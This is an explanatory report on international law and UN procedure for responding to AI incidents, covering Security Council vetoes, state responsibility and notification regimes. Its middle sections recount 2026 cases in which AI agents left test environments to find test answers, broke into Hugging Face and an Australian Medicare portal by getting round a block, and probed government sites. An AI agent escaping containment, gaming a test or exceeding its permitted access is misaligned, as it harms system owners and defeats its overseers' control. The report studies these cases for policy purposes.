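# International responses to AI incidents and the major powers' disagreement over escalation

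## The steps states can take after an incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or misuse causes harm or unauthorised access, or comes close to doing so. Often the company that built the system and the people harmed are in the same country, and that country's courts and regulators handle the matter. When they are in different countries, it is harder for the injured government to respond. Suppose an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision) built by a foreign company shuts down a port's control system. The port's government cannot search the company's offices, seize its records or order it to switch the agent off. It has to go through the government that can, and if that government refuses, it has to find other ways to apply pressure.

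Over decades, states have built procedures for responding to incidents involving reactors, pathogens, chemical weapons and computer intrusions. The United States, China, Russia and the European powers disagree about which of these procedures to use after an AI incident, and about who may decide to use them. Their disagreement is especially important because China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and any one of them can block most Council action.

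### Four steps and two kinds of escalation

*Notification* means that one state tells another, or an international body, that an incident has happened. *Consultation* means talks in which one state asks another to explain or correct something, before anyone has made a finding against it. *Referral* means that a state or a treaty body sends a case to the UN Security Council. *Enforcement* covers measures that penalise a state or force a change, such as sanctions, interdiction (stopping and searching ships or cargo) or military force. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto enforcement by the Council, even when the case concerns its own conduct.

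Two other steps are usually needed between the talks and the penalty. *Attribution* establishes who caused the incident and who is responsible for it. Where a treaty covers the matter, its governing body may also make a *non-compliance finding*, a formal decision that a state has broken its obligations.

Under Article 33 of the United Nations Charter of 1945, the parties to a dispute that could endanger international peace must first try negotiation, enquiry, mediation or some other peaceful means of their choice. If those means fail, Article 37 requires them to refer the dispute to the Security Council. But Article 35 allows any member state, injured or not, to bring a dispute or a worrying situation to the Council or the General Assembly without waiting for talks to fail. The Secretary-General can also alert the Council on his own initiative under Article 99.

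*Escalation* is a move from a milder response to a stronger one, while *conflict escalation* is the worsening of the conflict itself. The two can move in opposite directions. Under Article 40, for instance, the Council may call on the parties to accept provisional measures to stop a situation from getting worse, which is a stronger response meant to calm the conflict. The state on the receiving end seldom sees it that way. On 31 January 2022, a little over three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States had the Council meet on the Russian troops at the Ukrainian border. *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*, Sievers and Daws's update to their handbook on Council procedure, recounts how the American representative defended this stronger response by saying that her government had already held more than 100 private meetings and that the time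 had come for a public one. Her Russian colleague accused her of escalating the conflict, calling the meeting "megaphone diplomacy".

### Accident, attack and breach

The appropriate step depends on what happened. After an accident, the injured state mainly needs to know what failed and whether it will fail again, so notification and consultation are the most useful steps. Punishment may even do damage, because it would tempt the next government that has an accident to keep quiet about it.

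If a criminal group deliberately used the system to cause harm, the injured state will want help from the police where the group operates. If another state did so, Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which prohibits the threat or use of force, may apply, and an "armed attack" gives the injured state a right of self-defence under Article 51. A state that uses this right must immediately report what it has done to the Security Council, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the necessary measures itself. The Charter does not define force or armed attack, and its drafters had armies in mind, so governments can argue at length about whether a destructive software intrusion qualifies.

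A breach is a state's failure to do what it promised, whether or not anyone is harmed. For example, a government commits a breach if it has agreed to report serious AI incidents within a day but stays silent for a month. The natural response is to ask for an explanation, then seek a formal finding and a remedy. Under Article 36 of the UN Charter, the Security Council should consider that legal disputes generally belong before the International Court of Justice, the UN's court in The Hague. If the losing state ignores the judgment, the winner may go back to the Council under Article 94. If no agreement covers the conduct, the injured state can rely only on general rules of international law, which leave more room for denial.

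The categories overlap. An accident becomes a breach when a state that promised to warn others of accidents conceals it. On the first day, the victim often cannot tell which kind of incident it is facing. AI agents make this harder because an agent may enter a network that no one told it to enter, which looks like an attack to the people who run the network but an accident to the agent's developers.

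States can bring an incident to the UN despite this uncertainty. Under Article 34 of the UN Charter, the Security Council may investigate any situation that might lead to friction between states, and under Article 14 the General Assembly may recommend measures for a situation "regardless of origin". The wording of Article 39, which opens the way to sanctions and force, does not limit a "threat to the peace" to deliberate acts. How an incident is classified affects which responses are lawful and sensible much more than it affects who may discuss it.

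### How the Security Council decides

The Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent and ten elected by the General Assembly for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, each member has one vote and every decision needs nine votes in favour. On all matters that are not procedural, which diplomats call substantive, the nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". This requirement gives the permanent members their veto, although the word "veto" does not appear in the Charter.

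In practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a text, although the phrase, read literally, would make an abstention enough to block it. The United Nations' *Voting System* page describes abstention as an option for a permanent member that does not fully agree with a text but is willing to let it through. Resolution 2504 of 2020, on aid deliveries to Syria, passed with one permanent member in favor and the other four abstaining, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, the website that accompanies the handbook. A permanent member's "no" counts as a veto only when the text received at least nine votes in favor and would otherwise have passed.

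In the UN's early years, members disagreed over which matters were procedural and sometimes held a preliminary vote to decide this before voting on the matter itself. *Procedural Vote* (2024), by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, lists the matters that practice has since established as procedural. These include putting an item on the agenda, convening or suspending a meeting, inviting someone to speak and calling an emergency session of the General Assembly. No permanent member can therefore keep an incident off the agenda by itself. It can demand a vote, but the item stays off the agenda only if fewer than nine members support its inclusion.

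States that oppose a Security Council meeting sometimes force a procedural vote on whether to hold it. Sievers and Daws count 32 procedural votes between 2000 and August 2025, 19 of them over adopting the agenda. The January 2022 meeting on Ukraine went ahead by ten votes to two, with three abstentions. A 2018 meeting at which the UN's human rights chief was to speak about Syria did not go ahead, because it received eight votes and needed nine. If the permanent members split three to two, the three need the support of six of the ten elected members to open a discussion.

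Permanent members of the Security Council regularly use the veto on substantive questions. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) counts 320 vetoes, on 264 drafts and amendments, up to the end of 2025. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 155 of them, the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 21 and France 18. The United Kingdom and France have cast none since December 1989. Vetoes stopped seven draft resolutions in 2024, more than in any year since 1986.

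The Council needs nine votes and no veto to act, and its powers depend on which chapter of the Charter it uses. Under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, it may investigate, urge the parties to negotiate, and recommend a procedure or the terms of a settlement, but the parties may decline the recommendation. Chapter VII allows coercive measures, but the Council must first determine, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, or take military action under Article 42 if it considers those measures inadequate. All member states have agreed, in Article 25, to carry out the Council's decisions.

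After an AI incident, a Chapter VI resolution might recommend that the developer's government hand over the system's logs. A Chapter VII resolution could oblige every state to stop trading with the developer. Article 41 also lists the interruption of "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", which on an ordinary reading covers data links.

One clause in Article 27(3) seems to prevent a state from voting in its own case. In decisions under Chapter VI, and in some decisions about regional settlement, "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting". Members complied at first. Security Council Report cites eight instances of compliance between 1946 and 1951, and one scholar's count of sixteen failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. The usual example of a member not voting for this reason is Argentina in June 1960, when the Council took up the removal of the Nazi fugitive Adolf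 Eichmann from Argentina to Israel.

The duty to abstain under Article 27(3) came back into discussion on 25 February 2022, when Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine. Eleven members had voted for the draft. Norway said that Russia should have abstained "in the spirit of the Charter", which Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2022) reads as an indirect reference to Article 27(3), but Russia's vote stood. Earlier that month, Lawfare's *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?* had described the duty as obligatory in theory but voluntary in practice. That seems right, although some lawyers maintain that the duty is still binding. At a Council debate in November 2025, nine states from outside the Council, two of them speaking for groups, called for members to observe the rule, but no sitting member joined them.

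A government that wants to vote despite the duty to abstain can call the matter a "situation" rather than a dispute, or deny that it is a party to the dispute. It can also argue that the draft resolution falls under Chapter VII, where the duty does not apply. Drafters often leave the chapter unnamed because the ambiguity helps members agree. After an AI incident, the government could also argue that the dispute is with a private company. Even full compliance with the duty would have limited effect, because a Chapter VI resolution can only make recommendations, and a permanent member allied with the accused state could still veto it if that member were not a party to the dispute.

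### What the General Assembly can do after a veto

All 193 member states sit in the General Assembly, and none has a veto there. Under Articles 10, 11 and 14 of the United Nations Charter, the Assembly may discuss almost anything and recommend measures. Recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, and they are not binding. Article 12 bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Security Council is dealing with it. This restriction has weakened over time, and the Assembly now regularly takes up matters that are also before the Council.

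The best-known way to move a matter from the UN Security Council to the General Assembly dates from the Korean War. In *Uniting for peace* (1950), the Assembly resolved to take up any apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression on which the Council fails to act because its permanent members are divided. It may then recommend collective measures, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If the Assembly is not in session, it can meet within twenty-four hours of a request from a majority of UN members or from nine Council members (originally seven, before the Council grew). The Council's request is procedural, so permanent members cannot veto it. On 27 February 2022, two days after the Russian veto, the Council voted eleven to one, with three abstentions, to refer the situation in Ukraine to the Assembly (Global Issues,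 *Security Council vote sets up emergency UN General Assembly session on Ukraine*, 2022). By Security Council Report's count, the Council has used the procedure eight times and the Assembly has invoked it five times.

These sessions have had some practical results. In November 2022 the Assembly recommended a register of the damage that Russia had caused in Ukraine, and six months later the Council of Europe, which is not part of the UN, set one up in The Hague. In 2016, without using Uniting for Peace, the Assembly created a body to collect and preserve evidence of crimes in Syria. A state harmed by a foreign AI system might well want both a record of its losses and a safe place for the evidence, though neither would compel the developer's government to hand anything over.

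Since 2022, UN General Assembly resolution 76/262, *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast*, has required the Assembly's president to convene a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency special session is already dealing with the same situation. The state that cast the veto may speak first. It does not have to explain itself, but every such state has so far chosen to speak. The Assembly had held thirteen of these debates by the end of 2025.

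France, the United Kingdom and the United States co-sponsored the resolution, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. But the permanent members disagreed about its purpose, as their statements in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution* show. Russia objected to the resolution as an instrument for putting pressure on the Council, and China expected it to cause procedural confusion. France, though a co-sponsor, said the Assembly could not become a judge of the Council or its members.

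### An invented vote

Suppose the port belongs to a small state, Norland, and the agent's developer is based in P, a permanent member of the Security Council. Norland's engineers trace the shutdown to the agent. P calls it an accident, offers private talks, and stops answering after two weeks. Norland then writes to the Council under Article 35 of the UN Charter.

P objects to holding a meeting, so the Council votes on the agenda. Ten members are in favour, P and an ally are against, and three abstain. The meeting goes ahead, and Norland, which can take part but not vote, speaks about the ships that could not unload. Three elected members then propose a draft resolution under Chapter VI. It asks P to preserve the agent's logs and asks the Secretary-General to send investigators. Eleven members vote for it, P votes against, and P's ally and two others abstain. Norland's supporters protest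 that P is a party to the dispute and should have abstained. P replies that the dispute, if there is one, is between Norland and a company. The Council has no settled way of deciding who is right, and P's veto defeats the draft.

Within ten working days, the Assembly debates the veto. P speaks first and repeats that the shutdown was an accident. The Assembly then votes 118 to 9 to recommend that P release the logs. P is not obliged to release them and does not. Norland has had a public hearing and won majorities in both the Council (eleven of fifteen votes) and the Assembly, but it still does not know why its port stopped working.

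If three of the eleven supporters had abstained, the draft would have had eight votes, too few to pass. P's "no" would then not have counted as a veto, and resolution 76/262 would not have required the Assembly to hold a debate. Nor does the resolution require a debate if P lets others know in advance that it will vote against the draft and the sponsors decide not to put it to a vote. Diplomats call this a pocket veto. Security Council Report warns that such cases are very hard to document, because members seldom circulate a draft as an official document unless they expect it to pass.

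## When an AI incident becomes an international matter

The port in Norland is invented, but AI agents have broken into real computer systems. In June 2026, an agent run by the American company OpenAI entered an Australian government system without permission. A month later, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world. Other AI companies then disclosed intrusions by their own systems.

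No treaty specifies which of these events other states may treat as their concern. Four criteria seem plausible: the harm crossed a border, it reached a public system, a state was involved, or the incident exposed a danger to everyone. The intrusion in Australia met the first two and drew the strongest known response from any government. But the Australian government directed its response at the company and Australia's own laws.

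### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents were meant to stay in a closed test environment, but they left it to look for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI (2026) had reported in an earlier notice that the agents also used four accounts on four other services.

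Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. It shut down the model mainly responsible, delayed training its most advanced models and brought in outside investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working on OpenAI's premises for six days in total in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026) put the number of agents at about 1,200 in a summary published a day later under the same title. OpenAI chose the investigators and, as Fortune (2026) reported, asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July.

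Both companies are American, so the matter stayed domestic and no foreign government had to ask Washington for anything. Some people thought the domestic response was too gentle. Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute in California, mocked OpenAI for presenting the affair as a "partnership" with its victim. In a post that The National (2026) quoted, she wrote that she would have expected someone to go to prison.

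It makes more sense to judge whether an intrusion is an international incident by where the people and institutions it harmed are than by where the machines are, because the location of the machines would make nearly every intrusion into a large online service international. The break-in may have crossed a border by that measure, since the agents collected credentials from Hugging Face machines in four regions, and a cloud provider's regions often lie in different countries. Hugging Face also has users in many countries, and if the agents had altered or destroyed those users' work, their governments would have had a reason to get involved.

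### The Medicare portal

The Australian case crossed a border under any interpretation. OpenAI had set an agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The agent entered an Australian government website of statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. When the site blocked some of the agent's requests, it found a way around the block.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, which was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion internally by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. It said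 that the agent had read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Press reports, including TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, put the delay at 84 days, counting from 18 June to 10 September. But that count starts with an American date and ends with an Australian one. When the email reached Canberra, it was still 9 September in San Francisco, so the delay was 83 days on either country's calendar. OpenAI did not know what its agent had done for up to 54 of those days, and then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia.

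The Australian government then lost time too. OpenAI had emailed an inbox where the public can report security flaws, and staff at Services Australia first read the message about a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email. Meanwhile, officials worried that OpenAI would go public before they did, and the agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask the company to publish nothing without "mutual agreement".

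Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the intrusion on 23 September while attending the UN General Assembly in New York. He had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic intelligence agency. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". He also thought the intrusion might have been illegal. The taskforce was to consider whether anyone had committed an offence and whether the police should take the case, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

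On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it had since learned to warn people even when its information was incomplete. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without the company's email. A government can apply the criteria in this section only if it knows that an incident happened, and in this case Australia depended on a foreign company to tell it.

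On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a "rapid review" but did not publish the review. The third recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that this creates no duty yet and has no start date. The published wording is more cautious than Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026), which reported that Australia would create a regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. The government also wants to examine a new offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm, and it plans to legislate in 2027.

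OpenAI will probably face no penalty. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because no one had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The same article reports that the intrusion broke no current law, but the police statement does not establish this, since they had not investigated.

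### Public systems in the United States and at the UN

In 2026, OpenAI agents visited American government websites in ways the company had not intended. These incidents stayed domestic, although intrusions into government computers seem more serious than intrusions into company ones, because government computers hold citizens' records and run public services. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed activity on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and activity involving Census Bureau data. It said the agents had obtained only public information. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reported that Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, had found that agents apparently from OpenAI also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. The lab also found suspicious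 activity aimed at the Justice Department and at websites of five states, though it could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI.

US agencies responded mostly by checking whether they had been affected. The SEC contacted OpenAI and said it knew of no unauthorised access to non-public information. The Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, confirmed that the data were public, and the Education Department found no effect on its systems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports these replies and a similar one from the city of Chicago. The United States was both the victim and the developer's home state, so it could have subpoenaed or prosecuted the company without consulting another government. Australia could not do that with a company in San Francisco. Public ownership of the affected system therefore makes an incident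 international only when the system belongs to a country other than the developer's.

One of the affected systems belonged to UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), the UN's trade agency in Geneva, which said that an OpenAI model had targeted its statistics website more than 16,000 times between April and June. The model obtained no confidential information and did not interrupt the service. UNCTAD called for mandatory reporting, according to Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026). UNCTAD was involved as a victim, and it learned of the activity from the company. In 1949 the International Court of Justice advised that the UN could bring a claim against a state that had injured it, but in this case the UN would still have to show that a state, and not just a company, was responsible.

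### State involvement and danger to everyone

If a government orders an AI system into another country's network, the two governments have an ordinary international dispute. None of the cases that companies disclosed in 2026 is known to involve such an order. OpenAI's agents were doing internal tests. Anthropic, another American AI developer, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic later told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites.

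The evidence on the other two companies, Google and Meta, is weaker. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news item, reports that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a security test in May, but attributes this only to earlier reports. Hindustan Times lists Meta among developers whose agents had tried to breach companies, universities or government organisations, sometimes successfully. These accounts do not establish where the victims were or whether any government responded, so they cannot show whether either case was international.

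An incident can meet the fourth criterion whoever the victim was. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and expected other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If OpenAI is right, every state with computers on the internet has an interest in knowing what went wrong, even if all the damage was in one country. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, which supports this view. Most of the incidents may have been trivial, and the company says that a notice does not necessarily mean there was a security incident. But no single government sees all of them, and a flaw that does little harm to a statistics website could do serious harm to a hospital.

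It is hard to say where this criterion stops applying. A model that shows a dangerous ability in a laboratory without harming anyone may reveal as much about future risk as one that breaks into a company. A government that wanted to slow down a foreign competitor could call almost any such result a danger to the world, and the competitor's government would suspect it of doing so. Danger to everyone is a good reason to share information about an incident, but a weaker reason to demand that another state hand over evidence or accept a penalty, unless the states have first agreed on how serious the danger must be.

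### No known protest

By late November 2026, no state was publicly known to have formally protested a specific AI incident or written to the Security Council about one. Governments often deliver protests in confidence, so some may have gone unreported. But in the Medicare case, the public record shows that the Australian prime minister complained to the head of a company, not that he complained to the American government.

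Albanese had an obvious opportunity to do more by bringing the incident to the UN Security Council, as Australia could have done under Article 35 of the UN Charter. He was in New York when he announced the intrusion, and Altman was speaking there the same day at a Council meeting on AI.

Australia has not explained why it chose the domestic route, but several reasons are easy to guess. The harm was small, and OpenAI was cooperating by then. The United States is Australia's main ally and could have vetoed any resolution. The two governments were already at odds over Australia's rules for American social media companies. Above all, Australia could put pressure on OpenAI without other countries' help. The company sells its products there, and it sent a senior executive to apologise to a parliamentary committee. A poorer country with a small market might get no response from the company, so it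 would have more reason to seek help from other states.

### When a state answers for a private developer

If Australia had complained to Washington, it would have had to explain why the United States was responsible for what a private company's software did. States are generally not responsible for what companies on their territory do. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the exceptions in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

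Under Articles 4 and 5, a state is responsible for its own organs, such as ministries and armed forces, and for companies when they exercise governmental powers that its law has given them. Under Article 8, it is responsible for private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Under Article 11, it is responsible for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. Nothing public suggests that the American government ordered, directed or endorsed the Medicare intrusion. Licensing a developer or buying its software would not be enough to make the government responsible.

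Lawyers disagree about how much control Article 8 requires. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for abuses by the contras, Nicaraguan rebels it had armed and financed. The court held that responsibility required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999 the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test, "overall control", for organised armed groups, but the International Court of Justice reaffirmed its stricter test in 2007. Under that test, a state that only funds an AI developer is very unlikely to be responsible for what the developer's agents do.

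The rules also assume that someone controls the conduct in question, and the 2026 incidents happened because nobody controlled it. Suppose a ministry pays a company to gather public data abroad, and the company's agent breaks into a server to get the data. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to private persons does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. Suppose instead that the ministry runs the agent itself. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their instructions. One lawyer could argue that the agent is a tool, so whatever it does is the ministry's act. Another could argue that software is not an organ and that an action no official chose is closer to a malfunction. No international court has decided this question. The first view seems to me stronger as policy than as settled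 law, because the second would let a government escape responsibility by supervising its agents less.

Under the duty of *due diligence*, a state can also be responsible for its own failure to act, even when it is not responsible for what the company did. The duty requires reasonable effort, so a state that did what it reasonably could is not at fault merely because harm occurred. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that damaged land in the American state of Washington. The tribunal limited the principle to serious harm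 established by clear and convincing evidence.

Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts, which included all five permanent members of the Security Council, agreed that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful acts committed by computer, but made this a voluntary norm. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have since said that due diligence is a legal obligation in cyberspace. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel have said that they do not see enough state practice to establish such an obligation. Australia said in 2017 that a state that knows of a wrongful act coming from its territory, and can stop it, should take reasonable steps to do so.

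Even lawyers who accept the duty disagree about when it begins. Some hold that a state must act only once it knows of a particular harmful operation. Others extend the duty to operations the state should have known about, and some would add a duty to regulate dangerous activities in advance. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of cyber law by an international group of experts, accepts the "should have known" standard but rejects a general duty of prevention. Environmental law goes further. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm would have states assess the risks of hazardous activities and decide beforehand whether to authorise them. But those articles cover only harm through physical consequences, so they would not apply to a copied file.

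On the narrow view, Australia's claim over the June intrusion would be weak. The harm was slight, OpenAI's security team recorded the intrusion only in August, and there is no public evidence that the American government knew of it before then. The claim would be stronger on the broader view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed signs that its models were escaping their test environments weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. But the American government should not necessarily have noticed what OpenAI missed, unless it had a duty to supervise the tests. Washington would find it harder to deny responsibility for a similar intrusion after July 2026. By then OpenAI had publicly described how its agents could leave a test and enter other people's systems, so the American government could no longer say it had no reason to expect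 such an intrusion.

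## Notification: warning another state

Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion from OpenAI, and no treaty required the American government to send its own warning. Notification is the mildest response to an incident. A state can notify another without accusing anyone or asking for anything, so governments that would never accept an inspection can often agree to notification. The United States and China agreed to it for AI in September 2026, although as far as outsiders can tell, they agreed only on a channel for warnings, not on a duty to send them.

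### What a notification duty must settle

Suppose that P, the permanent member in the invented case of Norland's port, had promised to warn Norland of "serious AI incidents". An AI agent built in P enters the port's control system on a Monday and stops the cranes a week later. If the *trigger* for the duty is harm, P need not warn Norland during that week, when a warning would be most useful. If the trigger is unauthorised access, P must send a warning on the first day, but it must also send one for every trivial intrusion, and Norland's officials may stop reading them.

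For the *deadline*, the starting point matters more than the number of hours. In the Medicare case, OpenAI may have noticed the intrusion only weeks later, which would have made a deadline of 24 hours after the event impossible to meet. If the deadline had run from discovery, Australia would have been warned by 13 August, four weeks earlier than it was. If the deadline runs only from the end of an assessment, a slow assessment delays the warning.

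A warning should go to an office that has staff at night and knows whom to call. To help the receiving state protect itself, the warning should cover which system the AI agent entered, how it got in and whether it is still there. The sender may hesitate to explain how the agent got in, because that would help others repeat the intrusion and show a rival what the model can do.

Both sides also need to know what happens after an alert. The receiver might have to reply, keep the message secret, or promise not to use it against the sender.

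### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout that morning. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material may cross a border in amounts that could affect another state's safety. The state that had the accident must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA. Article 5 lists what the notification must cover, including the time and place, the assumed cause, the weather and the likely course of the release. Each party names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps its own open around the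 clock. Under Article 6, the notifying state must also respond promptly when an affected country asks for more information.

The duty to notify covers accidents at private plants under a state's jurisdiction as well as at its own, so a government must report a company's accident even if the government is not legally responsible for it. A similar rule for AI would avoid most of the argument over when a state answers for a private developer, because the state would be answerable only for failing to give warning.

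The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident makes notification voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons, though all five permanent members of the UN Security Council have said they would report those too. Its larger weakness is that it relies on the state where an accident happened to report it. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew the source, and none said they did. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia runs the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied there had been an accident. The levels over most of Europe were too low to endanger anyone, so even a state that admitted the release could have argued that it had no duty to report it.

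### Epidemics

The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in their present form in 2005, bind 196 parties and specify more exactly when a state must give notice. Officials assess whether an outbreak has a serious effect on public health, is unusual or unexpected, could well spread abroad, and could well lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the state must notify the WHO. It must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox. The state has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and must notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment.

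Unlike the IAEA under the nuclear convention, the WHO does not have to wait for the state to report. It may act on news from other sources and ask the government to confirm it, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China noticed a statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. Without waiting for China to report the cases, the WHO asked it for information the next day and received it on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline.

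The WHO's Director-General can also declare a public health emergency of international concern. He must consult the affected state and a committee of experts, but neither can veto his decision. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox although most of the committee's members opposed it. The declaration allows him to issue non-binding recommendations. No international official can declare a comparable emergency after an AI incident.

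The regulations have been least successful at protecting states that report. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and Britain, the EU and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa within days. A government that saw this might well take longer to assess its next outbreak. The WHO also has less reach because the United States left in January 2026.

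### Cyber contact points

The UN keeps a global directory of contact points that states can use to warn each other about computer intrusions. A working group open to all member states agreed to create it in 2023, and the UN's disarmament office opened it in May 2024. Each state may name a diplomatic contact and a technical one, and more than 100 states have joined. The office tests the contacts from time to time by messaging them to see who replies.

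The directory doesn't specify what events a state must report, how soon, or what a warning must contain, and states can choose not to take part. It would have helped with the failure in Canberra in the Medicare case, because a message to a named official would probably not have sat unread in a public inbox. But the directory is for governments, so the American government, rather than OpenAI, would have had to learn of the incident and send the message.

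### Hotlines that went unanswered

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. In 1971 each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The United States and China also have direct lines, but mostly without a duty to notify, and the lines have often failed when the Americans needed them.

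On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near the southern Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed on the island with its crew of 24. The two presidents had had a direct line since 1998, but by American accounts the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral with good contacts in the Chinese military, spent about twelve hours trying to get a senior Chinese official to speak to him. China held the crew for eleven days.

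The second case began when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States in early 2023. China called it a civilian airship that had blown off course. An American fighter shot it down on 4 February, and Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, immediately asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. The two defence ministries had had a telephone link since 2008, but China refused the call. Its defence ministry said the shooting had not created the right atmosphere.

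Analysts of Chinese crisis behaviour usually explain such silences by saying that officials cannot speak until the leadership has settled on a position, and that Beijing suspects reliable crisis lines would encourage the United States to take more risks near China's coast. Both reasons still apply. If officials must wait for the leadership, a warning about a Chinese AI system could arrive days late.

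The two cases are an imperfect guide to AI alerts. In both, the Americans wanted a conversation, which required the other government to respond. An alert about an intrusion is useful even without a reply, as long as someone reads it and closes the gap in the network. Unlike in those cases, the message would also come from the government whose side caused the trouble. An AI channel is therefore more likely to fail because that government never sends an alert than because the other does not respond.

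### The US-China AI channel before 2026

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at their November 2023 summit in Woodside, California, that their governments should hold talks on the risks of AI. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line.

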